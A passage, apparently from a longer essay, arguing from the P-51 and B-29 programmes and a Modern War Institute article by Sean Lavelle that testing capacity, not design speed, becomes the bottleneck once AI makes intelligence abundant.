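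Designers also have to know what to design. Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineer, recalls in an article for the Modern War Institute that the P-51 fighter had poor range and performed badly at high altitude until pilots reported the problem and engineers gave it the Merlin engine. A faster designer without those reports might have improved the wrong thing. Lavelle expects laboratories, test ranges and factories to become the scarce resources once intelligence is abundant, and he wants the United States to expand them before then. A programme that begins with idle test stands could start testing AI's designs at once. The B-29's engineers, by contrast, had very little test flying to learn from before the crash.
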